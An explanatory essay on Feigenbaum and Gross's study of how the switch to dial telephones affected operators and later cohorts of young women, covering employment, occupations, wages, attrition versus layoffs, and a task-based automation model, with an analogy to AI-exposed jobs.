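That leaves 27 women, more than a third. Feigenbaum and Gross do not say what happened to them. Some may have been looking for work, and others may have married, moved away or stopped looking. If none of them had a job, 65% of the displaced women were employed a year after the cutover.

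Even among the women who found work, many had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less afterwards. At most 25 of the 78 were operating a switchboard of some kind, counting everyone who had gone back to the telephone company.

Seven women in the survey, or 9%, were working on private switchboards, much more than the 0.4-point increase in the linked sample. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered only women who had lost their jobs, a year after the loss, while many women in the linked sample had resigned before the cutover. The next census might also have been taken years after the cutover, when some of the women who had moved to private switchboards would have left them.

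The survey covered only 78 women in two cities, so it cannot give reliable national percentages. It is useful because it recorded unemployment and lower wages in the first year, which the census did not capture.

### What a census every ten years cannot record

"Ten years later" means ten years after the first census, not after the cutover. Operators in a city that converted in 1921 had nine years to adjust before the 1930 census, while those in a city that converted in late 1929 had a few months. The results combine both groups. If a woman in the first city spent two years without work and then found a new job, the censuses would not show the gap.

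The data could hide even unemployment at the time of a census. Feigenbaum and Gross count people as working if they reported being in the labour force and gave an occupation, and a woman looking for a job could do both. The fall of about 4 points in the share working may therefore mostly reflect women who had given up paid work, and may leave out some jobless women who still wanted it.

Occupation scores use the median pay for each occupation, so they don't show changes in an individual's pay. If a senior operator became a typist and the median pay for both jobs was the same, her score would not change, even if she lost ten years of pay rises and started again at the bottom. The scores also leave out benefits, and the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, says operators' jobs came with "unusually generous perks".

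But the score may also exaggerate how much a young woman lost by leaving the switchboard. Operators were older and more experienced in 1940 than in 1920, so their 1940 median earnings probably overstate what a young operator would have earned twenty years earlier.

The census also did not record how displaced women got by, such as whether they used up their savings, moved back in with their parents or went without. Operators made many of their friends at the exchange, and Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that a cutover could break up those friendships, a possibility they leave to later research.

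## What happened to the next generation of young women?

Young women who reached working age after their city's cutover found far fewer openings at the switchboard, but they were about as likely to have a job as young women before it. More of them worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses, and the youngest tended to be in lower-paid occupations. The fall in operator jobs is beyond doubt. The estimated effect on overall employment is close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work.

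### Following cities instead of people

Researchers cannot trace the later cohorts the way they traced working operators, because nobody knows which women would have become operators if the jobs had still existed. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore tracked cities, calculating the share of each city's young women who were working, at school, married or employed as operators in each census from 1910 to 1940. A woman who was 18 in 1920 was 28 by 1930 and too old to be included, so the group was new in each census.

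The study covers white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in 2,845 cities that had up to 100,000 people in 1920. Of these cities, 261 had a cutover by 1940.

Young women's lives were changing everywhere, so comparing each city before and after its cutover would be misleading. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 20, the share working fell from 45.2% in 1920 to 28.3% in 1940 as more of them finished high school. Difference-in-differences removes the changes that all cities shared by subtracting the change in cities that did not convert from the change in cities that did.

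For example, by the 1930 census Lawrence had used dial telephones for more than five years, while Lowell still had none. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of young women working fell from 46% to 42% in Lawrence between 1920 and 1930. Judging by Lawrence alone, dial service would seem to have reduced the share by four percentage points. But if the share in Lowell fell from 44% to 40%, the estimated effect of dial service is zero. If it fell only to 41%, the estimated effect is a loss of one point.

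The real study makes this comparison across all the cities at once, and separately for each year of age. In simplified form, the equation is:

share working = β × (1 if the city has dial, 0 if not) + city effect + year effect + population effect + error

The city effect allows for permanent differences between cities, such as a mill town's consistently high share of working women. The year effect captures national changes, and the population effect lets large and small cities follow different trends. β is the estimated effect of a cutover.

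### Was the timing of cutovers an accident?

The method works only if employment in Lawrence and Lowell would have changed by the same amount had neither city converted to dial. This is easier to believe because chance played some part in which city converted first. The managers of AT&T's two dozen or so regional companies sometimes converted similar cities years apart for unrelated reasons. Lawrence and Lowell were both midsize manufacturing towns, yet they converted 14 years apart. Worcester, a slightly larger city with similar industries, converted between them, in June 1930.

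Across the whole country, however, a city twice as large as another was about ten percentage points more likely to convert by 1940. Converted cities were also richer and more likely to have had unionised operators, although population explained far more of the timing than either. Because the timing was far from random, the study compares cities of similar size.

A more serious worry is that telephone companies may have converted cities where jobs were plentiful. Other employers would then have hired the young women anyway, and dial would look less harmful than it was. Feigenbaum and Gross checked for this in several ways:

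- **Earlier trends.** They took cities that were about to convert and compared their previous ten years with those of cities that were not. Employment, schooling and marriage had changed by similar amounts in both.
- **Expected growth.** They predicted each city's job growth from its mix of industries and the national growth of those industries. Allowing for this prediction did not change the results.
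- **Migration.** If jobless young women had left the converted cities, the share working would have held up artificially. But the number of young women in those cities kept growing after the cutover.

The one clear difference in the first check was that the share of young women working as operators had been rising faster in cities that were about to convert, which fits AT&T's complaint that it needed ever more operators. The appendix to the 2022 draft adds that secretarial work may also have been growing faster in those cities. If so, some of the later growth in secretarial jobs would have happened without the switch to dial.

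Because cities converted to dial at different times, the standard calculation partly compares cities that converted late with cities that had already converted. This can distort the result if the effect of dial grew or faded over the years. The risk is small here because about nine in ten cities did not convert before 1940 and the effect on operator jobs was steady. Three newer methods designed to avoid the problem gave similar results for those jobs.

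### Most operator jobs for young women disappeared at once

The 50% to 80% fall in a city's young operators after a cutover usually reversed earlier growth.

The census is taken only every ten years, but it can still show how quickly the jobs disappeared because cities converted in different years. The 1930 census recorded some cities a few months after their cutover and others five or nine years after. Feigenbaum and Gross grouped the cities by time since cutover, in two-year steps, and found that the full fall in jobs appeared immediately. Close to 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared and did not come back. The youngest women lost the largest share.

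On average, a cutover reduced the share of working young women who were operators by 1.51 percentage points. Among all young women, the drop was smaller, at 0.66 points, because only about 40% of them worked. The 0.66-point figure is the one to compare with changes in the employment rate.

### How strong is the evidence on employment?

After a cutover, the share of young women who were working barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The standard error is 0.43 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9.

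For every 1,000 young women in a typical city, about 404 worked, and dial service eliminated six or seven operator jobs. If none of the women who would have held those jobs had found other work, about 397 would have been working. The best estimate is that the number stayed at 404, but the data are consistent with anything from 396 to 412, so they don't rule out a drop to 397.

Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge this, writing that they can rule out a loss as large as the shock itself only at "just above the 10% significance level". If dial had put all those young women out of work, chance would still produce an estimate this far from the truth about one time in nine. Researchers usually want that to be no more than one time in 20. Smaller losses are even harder to rule out. If half of the women had failed to find other work, an estimate near zero would not be surprising.

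The study was also unlikely to detect a loss. With a standard error of 0.43, an estimate has to be at least 0.84 points from zero to be statistically significant, which is more than all the operator jobs lost. Even if every lost job had left a young woman out of work, the study would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant fall. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence by itself.

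The estimate's closeness to zero is better evidence. A result of +0.03 is three to four times as likely if dial had no effect on employment as if every lost job left a young woman out of work. This favours the optimistic reading but does not prove it.

The next table gives the main results with their 95% ranges. All figures are percentage points of all young women. The last two rows come from the appendix to the 2022 draft.

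| Group | Change in share who were operators | Change in share working | Plausible range for share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 25 | −0.66 | +0.03 | −0.8 to +0.9 |
| Ages 16 to 20 | −0.75 | −0.01 | −1.1 to +1.1 |
| Ages 21 to 25 | −0.57 | +0.08 | −0.8 to +1.0 |
| Ages 16 to 25, 517 cities with continuous newspaper coverage | −0.78 | −0.29 | −1.4 to +0.8 |
| Ages 16 to 25, about 160 larger cities | −0.84 | +0.43 | −1.9 to +2.7 |

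Most cutover dates for smaller cities came from digitised local newspapers, so a city without one could have converted unnoticed and ended up in the wrong group, making the effect of dial look smaller than it was. The 517-city sample addresses this by including only cities with such newspapers for the whole period. Operator jobs fell more in this sample. The employment estimate also became slightly negative, at more than a third of the jobs lost, but its margin of error is so wide that this could easily be chance.

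Larger cities converted one exchange at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross used a different method for them. They compared each city's change in employment between 1920 and 1940 with the share of its telephones on dial by 1940. They found no fall in employment, but this estimate is the least precise in the table.

Other outcomes suggest that young women did not give up on paid work. In the main sample, cutovers had no clear effect on the share who were at school or married. The share with children rose slightly among those aged 16 to 20, but the rise came only from the 20-year-olds, so Feigenbaum and Gross suspect it was due to chance.

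The employment figure may also miss some unemployment, as in the study of working operators. It is an average, but in the quarter of cities where the Depression hit hardest, the share of young women working fell by about two percentage points after a cutover (see "Why did other jobs grow?").

### More waitresses and secretaries

The next table shows how the jobs of working young women changed after a cutover, in percentage points of all those working.

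| Occupation | Ages 16 to 25 | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

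Restaurant and secretarial work together gained 1.33 points, close to the 1.51 points operators lost. Feigenbaum and Gross found no significant growth in factory work, domestic service, teaching or nursing, the other common jobs for young women.

The table cannot show whether new jobs replaced the old ones, because the shares of working women in each occupation always add up to 100%. If the operators' share falls by 1.51 points, the other occupations' shares must rise by a total of 1.51 points, whether or not anyone found a new job.

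Suppose a city has 1,000 working young women, including 29 operators, 116 secretaries and 42 restaurant workers. A cutover eliminates 15 operator jobs, and the 15 women who would have held them stay at home, so 985 women are now working. There are still 116 secretaries, but their share has risen from 11.6% to 11.8%, and the restaurant workers' share has risen from 4.2% to 4.3%. Both occupations appear to have grown, although neither employs more women.

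The question is whether these two occupations grew by more than this arithmetic would produce. Feigenbaum and Gross calculated that if the lost share had simply been spread over all other jobs in proportion to their size, secretarial work would have gained about 0.18 points and restaurant work about 0.06. The estimated gains were much larger:

- **Restaurant work** gained 0.81 points, about 0.75 more than the arithmetic predicts. The standard error is 0.20, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.
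- **Secretarial work** gained 0.52 points, about 0.34 more than the arithmetic predicts. The standard error is 0.25, so this extra growth could be chance. Some of it may also continue the faster growth that seems to have begun before the cutovers.

The evidence that young women moved into restaurant work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they moved into office work. This matters because the office jobs were better, and accounts of the case tend to mention them first.

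Even extra growth in both occupations would show only that working women were doing different jobs. The employment rate would show whether as many young women were working as before, but it has a wide margin of error.

### Lower-paid occupations for the youngest

Some of the alternatives paid about as well as the switchboard. A 1926 survey of clerical salaries by the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group, covered 416 firms in 18 large cities. From its figures, Feigenbaum and Gross estimated median weekly pay for women:

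| Occupation | Median weekly pay, 1926 |
|---|---|
| Office machine operators | $22.71 |
| Switchboard operators | $22.00 |
| Junior stenographers | $20.97 |
| Experienced typists | $20.50 |

An experienced typist therefore earned about 7% less than a switchboard operator. Restaurant work paid less than any of these jobs.

The effect on average pay depended on age. After a cutover, the average occupation score fell by about 1% for working women aged 16 to 25. It fell by 1.9% for those aged 16 to 20 and hardly changed for those aged 21 to 25. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a summary of an earlier draft, put the dividing line at about 18. Women aged 19 to 22 were in occupations that paid about as well as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more often in lower-paid ones.

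A 1% fall could mean a serious loss for a few women, because it is an average over all working young women, and only about 1.5% of them would have been operators. If those women bore the whole fall, each would have been in an occupation that paid less by about two-thirds of an average young woman's earnings. But the estimate is rough, and the true average fall could be close to zero. The score may also exaggerate the loss, as it may for working operators.

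These women may not have had low scores for long. A 17-year-old waitress in one census could have been a secretary by the next, but the city-level study does not track individuals, so it cannot show whether a worse first job held anyone back.

### Did wages fall?

Employment could also have held up because young women accepted lower wages. If hundreds of women who would have been operators applied for work in shops and offices instead, employers could have hired them all at lower pay, and occupation scores would not reflect the drop in pay.

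Of the four censuses, only the one in 1940 recorded pay, so Feigenbaum and Gross could look only at a single year. They divided each person's wage income for 1939 by the number of weeks worked, and made three comparisons:

1. Young women in cities that converted shortly before 1939 with those in cities that converted shortly after.
2. Young women with older women, in cities with and without dial, because dial mostly eliminated young women's jobs.
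3. Young women with men.

None of the comparisons showed a consistent fall in wages, either for young women as a whole or in the occupations that grew. But the test relied on only 72 cutovers, and its results were too noisy to rule out a 10% change in either direction.

A plausible fall in wages would be much smaller than that. If each 1% cut in wages led employers to hire 0.5% more young women, wages would have to fall by about 3% to create jobs for the 1.5% who would have been operators. A fall of that size is well within the test's margin of error. The wage data therefore rule out a collapse in young women's pay but cannot show that their pay stayed the same.

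### Did anyone else lose out?

Feigenbaum and Gross found that young white women's share of jobs in the growing occupations did not rise after cutovers. This suggests that these occupations were hiring more people of every kind, and that young white women were not replacing other workers.

The appendix to the 2022 draft contains one possible exception. After a cutover, the share of Black women who worked in restaurants fell by about 0.33 percentage points, from an average of about 1%. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and it is one of more than a dozen estimates for different groups, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, some of the harm from automating the switchboard fell on women whom AT&T would not have hired as operators.

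## Did the jobs go through layoffs or reduced hiring?

Most of the jobs were lost through reduced hiring rather than layoffs, although the line between the two was not always clear. A telephone company needed a full staff at its manual switchboards until the night it switched to automatic equipment, and about a third as many operators the next morning. Before the Depression, companies could usually avoid dismissing many regular staff because many operators resigned each year and temporary workers filled the gaps.

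Two earlier findings give a rough idea of the split. Suppose a city has 100 operators and would still have 100 at the next census if it kept its manual switchboards. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate, full conversion leaves about 33 jobs, so 67 disappear. The results of Feigenbaum and Gross imply that, without conversion, incumbents would still have held about nine of those 67 jobs, or one in eight, and women who started later would have held the other 58. The two estimates come from different sets of cities, and the 58 include some women whom the company hired after the first census and laid off at the cutover.

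### Why the difference matters

A layoff harms an identifiable person. The operator knows which job she lost, newspapers can count her, and the company can offer her a transfer or money. If the company stops hiring instead, a school leaver who would have joined the exchange in 1928 takes a restaurant job and never learns what job she missed. She can't be compensated because nobody can identify her.

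Whether jobs go through layoffs or reduced hiring also affects who bears the loss. Later cohorts seem to have coped better than incumbents, so a company that shrinks its workforce by not replacing people who leave shifts the harm towards people who can adjust more easily.

Jobs that were never created are easy to confuse with layoffs. The Bell companies had 118,470 operators in 1921 and 143,979 in 1930. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that they would have needed 213,400 in 1930 if each operator had still handled only as many calls as in 1921. The difference, 69,421, is the number of jobs that were never created, and the companies' operator workforce grew by about 25,500 over the same period. A month after the Bureau published the figure, Science News' *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless* (1932) apparently reported it as a count of unemployed people.

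Dial was not responsible for all of the 69,421. For example, operators had also stopped repeating every number back to the caller, which let them handle about 10% more local calls at busy times. In one case the Bureau studied, the number of operators rose from 119 to 270 during a partial conversion to dial, but the Bureau still recorded a loss of 53 jobs because calls had grown even faster.

### How far resignations could go

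If a share *t* of the staff leaves each year and the company replaces nobody, the share remaining after *n* years is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Preparing for a cutover took two or three years, so the company knew well in advance that it would need fewer operators.

| Staff leaving each year | Left of 100 after two years | Left of 100 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 22 |
| 30% | 49 | 34 |
| 20% | 64 | 51 |
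| 10% | 81 | 73 |

At 40% a year, the highest turnover that AT&T reported, three years of resignations without replacement would have cut the staff by 78%, close to the 80% reduction its engineers projected for large cities. At 10% a year, a company that started with 100 operators and needed 33 after the cutover would still have had 73, or 40 too many.

Some operators were more likely to leave than others, but the calculation treats them all the same. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 are newer operators, of whom 63% leave each year, and 40 are long-serving, of whom 5% leave. Total turnover is still 40%, and 24 of the original women remain after ten years, close to the quarter that Feigenbaum and Gross found in cities without a cutover. But 44 remain after two years and 37 after three, instead of 36 and 22, and 34 of those 37 are long-serving.

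Resignations could therefore account for most of the staff reduction, but they ran out once the remaining operators were those with the most to lose. If the exchange needed 33 operators, the company would have four too many after three years. If it needed only 20, it would have 17 too many, nearly all of them women who had made a career of the job.

### How companies staffed a cutover

A company could not really stop hiring in advance, because callers needed operators until the cutover to automatic service. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, companies usually dealt with this by hiring temporary operators.

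In the example above, two years of resignations leave 44 regular operators, and the company fills the other 56 positions with temporary ones. After the cutover, the exchange needs 33 operators. The company can truthfully say that only 11 regular employees were surplus, and it may find them jobs elsewhere. But 67 of the 100 women who worked there the night before the cutover no longer have a job at that exchange. The number of layoffs depends on whether the end of a temporary job counts as one.

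The Bureau published yearly staff figures for one exchange, which switched almost entirely to dial in about 1927:

| Year | Experienced operators | Operators in training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 214 | 74 | 288 |
| 1926 | 244 | 35 | 279 |
| 1927 | 186 | 1 | 187 |
| 1928 | 157 | 0 | 157 |
| 1929 | 123 | 6 | 129 |
| 1930 | 120 | 4 | 124 |

Recruitment slowed before the cutover and then almost stopped. The number of operators hardly changed until the year of the cutover, then fell by a third in one year and by another third over the next three. The slower second fall looks like attrition, with the company keeping more operators than it needed and letting the number fall as people left. But customers may also have needed more help while they got used to dialling. The figures do not separate resignations from transfers and dismissals.

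Transfers were easy while the network was growing. The Bell companies had about 150,000 operators in the late 1920s, so at 40% turnover they would have had some 60,000 vacancies a year just from resignations. Dial and better working methods together removed the need for 7,000 to 9,000 operators a year from 1927 to 1929, so there were plenty of openings for surplus operators who lived near one.

That condition was easier to meet in a large city. According to Hansard (1930), the official record of the British Parliament, an MP asked how many telephonists in London had been displaced by automatic exchanges over the previous year. The Postmaster-General replied that none had been discharged, though some had moved between exchanges. His reply covers only discharges, so it leaves out any women whom the Post Office would otherwise have hired.

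London could convert one exchange and move its operators to another, while most smaller cities converted all at once. The operators Feigenbaum and Gross followed came from those smaller cities, so their losses were probably larger than in the biggest cities.

Some companies also tried to find their operators jobs outside the telephone business. In a 1933 report for the Women's Bureau, as quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross, Best called displaced operators a "large enough group to be of public interest" and noted that companies asked local employers to help find them jobs, though many were still unemployed for a time.

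Operators had little power to demand more, because company unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. Employers therefore largely decided what an operator received at a cutover.

### What changed in the Depression

This system depended on women resigning and on vacancies at other exchanges, both of which became less common after 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics judged that dial had directly caused relatively little unemployment before then, and that surplus staff became an acute problem only in the Depression.

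The number of Bell operators fell 11%, from 161,669 in 1929 to 143,979 in 1930. Dial and better methods removed the need for 18,700 operators that year, more than twice as many as in any of the previous three. If turnover had fallen to 10%, an assumed rate rather than a recorded one, resignations would have produced only about 16,000 vacancies across the Bell System, many of them far from the cities that were converting to dial.

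Companies responded partly by spreading the work among more operators. One exchange in the Bureau's study converted after the Depression began and had more surplus operators than resignations and transfers could absorb. It kept 310 of its 591 operators, many of them part-time, although at the usual rate of displacement it would have needed only about 220.

In November 1931 an official at another telephone company promised "employment to all our regular employees involved" in a planned cutover. The company had previously said only that it hoped to avoid layoffs. The promise did not cover temporary operators, and the official warned that regular staff might have to work part-time.

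The Bureau noted that plans like this one helped only people already on the payroll. No single company could do much about the fall in the total number of openings. That fall mattered more in a depression, because a young woman the telephone company did not hire was less likely to find other work.

### The same arithmetic for jobs exposed to AI

An employer that adopts AI can also choose between layoffs and attrition, depending on how many jobs it wants to cut, how soon, and how many people leave anyway. The next table uses the rearranged formula to show what share of staff must leave each year for a company to avoid layoffs.

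| Cut in jobs | Over one year | Over two years | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | 42% | 28% |

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 35% of a call centre's staff leave each year and 10% of an accounts department's do. If neither replaced the people who left, the call centre would halve its staff in about a year and seven months, and the accounts department in about six and a half years. If AI could do half the work of both within two years, the call centre would need few, if any, layoffs, while the accounts department would have to dismiss people, keep them on with less to do, or give them other work.

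So when turnover is high, jobs can disappear through reduced hiring, with few layoffs. This is a reason to look at hiring as well as layoffs when judging the effects of AI (see "Has AI affected jobs in the same way so far?").

Attrition would probably be slower than a company's past turnover suggests. Many people who leave a call centre go to another one, so their leaving doesn't shrink the occupation. If many employers stop hiring at the same time, workers have fewer places to go and resign less often. Dial affected one exchange at a time, and until 1929 most operators could still find work at manual switchboards elsewhere. AI can reach competing employers at once, which would make their situation closer to that of the telephone companies in 1930.

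The time available to plan also matters. A telephone company had two or three years, but a firm that can replace a task with software in a few months has less time to reduce its staff through resignations, unless it chooses to wait.

### Why did the operators grow older if older operators lost most?

Women over 25 lost the most when their city changed to dial. Operators became an older group as dial spread, but this doesn't mean that older women were more likely to keep their jobs.

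The next table uses totals and percentages from Feigenbaum and Gross to estimate the number of white, American-born women working as operators at telephone companies.

| Year | Aged 16 to 25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 52,000 | 11,000 |
| 1920 | 92,000 | 30,000 |
| 1930 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1940 | 42,000 | 92,000 |

Reduced hiring makes a workforce older even if the employer has no preference about age. A woman who joined at 18 in 1928 was 30 by 1940, and if the company hired few people after her, the average age rose every year. The telephone companies also preferred experienced women, which raised the average age further.

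Dial was not the only cause of the decline in young operators. In towns of 2,000 to 5,000 people, few of which had dial by 1940, the share of working women aged 16 to 20 who were operators fell from 4.0% to 1.9% during the 1930s. In cities of over 200,000, it fell from 4.8% to 1.0%. The Depression probably explains much of the fall in the small towns, because operators who kept their jobs left no vacancies for younger women.

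Cutovers did not create more operator jobs for older women. Feigenbaum and Gross found that women aged 26 to 35 in later cohorts were also less likely to be operators after a cutover, though the effect was smaller than for younger women. The growth in older operators must have come largely from cities that still had manual switchboards, or from operator work that dial service did not affect.

The apparent conflict mostly disappears when the losses are compared with how many women would have stayed without a cutover. Among women over 25 in places without one, the share working as operators ten years later exceeded that of their matched neighbours by far more than in any other age group. A cutover reduced this lead by the most percentage points, but it was still twice as large as the youngest group's.

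The losses were proportionally similar across age groups. A cutover removed 35% of the lead among women over 25, 30% among those aged 21 to 25 and 29% among those aged 16 to 20. In the stricter estimate, the figures are 30%, 33% and 30%. So in each age group, a woman who would otherwise have stayed at the switchboard had roughly a one-in-three chance of losing her place.

The companies' preference for experience protected long-serving operators against new recruits. It did not protect older operators more, because it gave them less advantage over younger ones who had also stayed. An operator who was 18 in 1920 and still at the switchboard in 1929 had at least nine years' experience.

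Another explanation, from Feigenbaum and Gross, is that older operators had spent years building skills that were useful only in that job, and often only to one employer. Office work, the alternative with the most similar pay, rewarded experience poorly, so a 35-year-old operator who became a typist could expect little credit for her years at the exchange.

Other employers may also have preferred younger women. Some clerical employers had marriage bars, rules against hiring married women or keeping women who married. About 30% of the women over 25 in the linked sample were married at the first census, compared with 6% of those aged 21 to 25, so such rules would have excluded a much larger share of the older group. AT&T had a policy of preferring single women, according to the historian Venus Green's *Race on the Line*, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, but the policy made little difference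 in practice.

The evidence for these last two explanations is weaker. About half of the displaced women over 25 stopped working, which fits both. But so did a little over a third of those aged 21 to 25 and more than half of the youngest, and both of these estimates are very imprecise. The data therefore cannot show that an older operator who lost her job was less likely than a younger one to find another.

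## Why did other jobs grow?

Feigenbaum and Gross considered six explanations for why restaurant and office work grew after cutovers. They concluded that employers had found new uses for the young women whom telephone companies no longer needed. They reached this conclusion mostly because the evidence fit the other five explanations badly. Their direct evidence for it covers secretaries but not waitresses. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, fewer young women had jobs after a cutover.

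### Production as a range of tasks

They favour an explanation from a general theory of automation. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) treats production as a range of tasks divided between machines and people.

The tasks lie along a line, from those that suit machines best to those in which people have the greatest advantage. Machines do every task below a boundary, I, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line, N. The line always has a length of 1, so it begins at N − 1. When an exchange converted to dial, connecting local calls moved to the machines' side of the boundary, while handling long-distance calls stayed on the people's side.

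The simplest version of the model assumes that the economy spends the same amount on every task. Labour's share, the part of all income that goes to workers as pay, then equals the fraction of tasks that people do:

labour's share = N − I

The average wage is that share of output per worker:

wage = (N − I) × output per worker

Technology can change the wage in three ways:

- **Displacement effect.** Automation raises I, so people do fewer tasks and labour's share falls.
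- **Productivity effect.** Machines do the automated tasks more cheaply, so output rises, and with it the demand for people in the tasks they still do.
- **Reinstatement effect.** Firms create new tasks that people do better than machines. This raises N, and labour's share rises with it. The oldest tasks, at the machines' end of the line, drop out.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that new tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. Automation can raise or lower labour demand, because its productivity effect increases demand while its displacement effect reduces it. A later review of the theory, *Tasks At Work* (2025), distinguishes automation from technology that makes workers better at tasks they already do. Dial was automation in the strict sense, since it did not help operators connect calls faster.

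### What it takes to keep wages level

Suppose output per worker is $100 a day and labour's share is 0.60, so the average wage is $60. Automation then moves 2% of all tasks to machines, and labour's share falls to 0.58. If output per worker doesn't change, the wage falls to $58. For the wage to return to $60, output per worker must rise by about 3.4%, to $103.45 (60 ÷ 0.58).

Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machine is. In the simplest version, the percentage rise in output is roughly the share of tasks automated multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new one. A machine that halves the cost of 2% of tasks raises output by about 1.4%. To raise it by 3.4%, the machine would have to do the work for less than a fifth of the old cost.

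| Situation | Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.60 | $100.00 | $60.00 |
| Machine costs the same as people | 0.58 | $100.00 | $58.00 |
| Machine halves the cost | 0.58 | $101.40 | $58.81 |
| Machine costs less than a fifth as much | 0.58 | $103.45 | $60.00 |
| Machine halves the cost, and new tasks restore the share | 0.60 | $101.40 | $60.84 |

A machine that is only somewhat cheaper than people lowers wages unless new tasks appear. In the model, new tasks may appear because automation makes labour cheaper, which makes further automation less attractive and gives firms a reason to invent new uses for people.

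The model describes a whole economy, but Feigenbaum and Gross studied one group of workers in individual cities. They could not observe I or N, so they looked for signs of each effect in wages, prices and the number of people in particular jobs.

### Lower pay, or other people's jobs

Young women may have had to accept lower pay to find other work. The 1940 data showed no consistent fall in wages but could not rule out a moderate one.

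The wage test has another weakness. In the theory, cheaper labour prompts firms to find new uses for people, so some fall in wages would also be compatible with new demand. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that wages need not visibly fall first, because everyone in a city knew about the cutover in advance and employers could plan for it. They also accept that new demand might explain growth in one occupation while lower wages explain it in another.

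Would-be operators also don't seem to have taken other people's jobs, because young white women's share of the growing occupations did not rise.

An earlier draft of the study also counted everyone in each occupation, whatever their age, sex or race. After a cutover, a city had about 6% more typists, stenographers and secretaries than it otherwise would have (plausible range 2% to 10%). It also had about 2% more restaurant workers, but the range runs from 4% fewer to 8% more. So offices seem to have employed more people in total. Restaurants may have too, or they may have employed about the same number of people, with more young white women among them.

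### Jobs that dial might have created

Automatic exchanges needed maintenance, but almost all the technicians were men. Telephone companies also hired some extra clerks, but too few to matter here. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cutovers did not change the share of working young women who had other jobs in the telephone industry, or who operated switchboards in other industries. Dialling probably did not create much work in ordinary offices either. Most telephones were in homes, and a call took only seconds to dial, so even a busy firm would have needed only a small fraction of one secretary's time for dialling.

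Dial could still have helped other jobs grow indirectly, through the productivity effect, if it had made telephone service cheaper or better. But customers usually paid more after a cutover to dial.

Dial service was only slightly faster. In AT&T's 1923 tests, it saved an average of 2.4 seconds per call. A business telephone carried roughly 2,150 calls a year, so dial saved about 1.4 hours per telephone per year, or 0.07% of a 2,000-hour working year. If every Bell business telephone had been on dial in 1922, the total saving would have been about 8 million hours, equivalent to about 4,000 full-time jobs, but it would have been spread too thinly for any employer to create a job from its share.

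A rate increase does not prove that dial made calls more expensive than they would otherwise have been, because connecting calls by hand was also getting more expensive in large cities. AT&T's savings on wages must have gone to someone, such as its shareholders or the factories that made its equipment. But these recipients were spread across the country, so their spending can hardly explain why restaurants hired more young women in the towns that had just converted to dial.

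Another technology might have created the new jobs if it reached the same cities at about the same time. The obvious candidates are electricity and motor vehicles, which spread quickly between 1900 and 1940 and changed the way many firms worked. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of electricians, car mechanics and truck drivers per head did not rise after cutovers, while the number of operators per head fell by almost half.

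The check had a good chance of detecting a coincidence in timing, since the number of car mechanics in these cities grew from about 600 in 1910 to 129,000 in 1940. But it would not detect the spread of new office equipment, which could have affected demand for typists more directly than electricity or cars.

### Secretaries in industries that had not hired them before

The remaining explanation is that employers found new uses for the women whom dial had freed. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the occupations that grew were similar to telephone work in skill and in the kind of women who did them, and think this unlikely to be chance. But the similarity would probably appear under any of the explanations, because employers kept many jobs closed to women. A school leaver who could not become an operator would have looked for work in offices, shops and restaurants whether or not employers there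 had found new uses for her.

The paper's better evidence is about where the new secretaries worked. Typists and secretaries existed long before dial, but an old occupation can provide new work if it spreads to an industry that has not used it before. The paper gives the example of a doctor who begins to employ a stenographer to take notes on patients. Stenography and note-taking already existed, but their medical use was new, and the job title "medical stenographer" appeared in this period.

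Other economists measure new work by counting the new titles in government dictionaries of occupations. Census returns are less useful for this because most secretaries gave their occupation as "secretary", so Feigenbaum and Gross looked at pairs of occupations and industries. For each city, they separated the industries that had employed a secretary in any earlier census back to 1900 from those that had not.

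Suppose a town's bank has long employed secretaries but its doctors never have. After the cutover, the bank hires one more secretary and the doctors hire four. The study would count the bank's new secretary as growth in an existing use and the doctors' four secretaries as new work.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came from industries that had not previously employed secretaries locally, and there was no significant growth in the others. This fits a wider spread of secretarial work across industries. The five industries that employed the most typists, stenographers and secretaries had 63% of them in 1910 and 46% in 1940.

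### How indirect the evidence is

The census recorded a woman's job title and industry, but not what she did all day. The first secretary in a town's law offices might have been doing something new, or the same work secretaries had done for decades in the next town's law offices. Feigenbaum and Gross count both as new work, since their theory allows for either. In a small town, a single hire could also be enough for an industry to count as a new employer of secretaries.

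They suggest that the adjustment may have been fast because lawyers and doctors had long wanted stenographers but faced too much competition from the telephone company for young women. If so, when the operators' jobs disappeared, these employers filled positions they had already wanted to fill rather than inventing new uses for labour. They may also have paid a slightly lower wage than they would have had to pay before.

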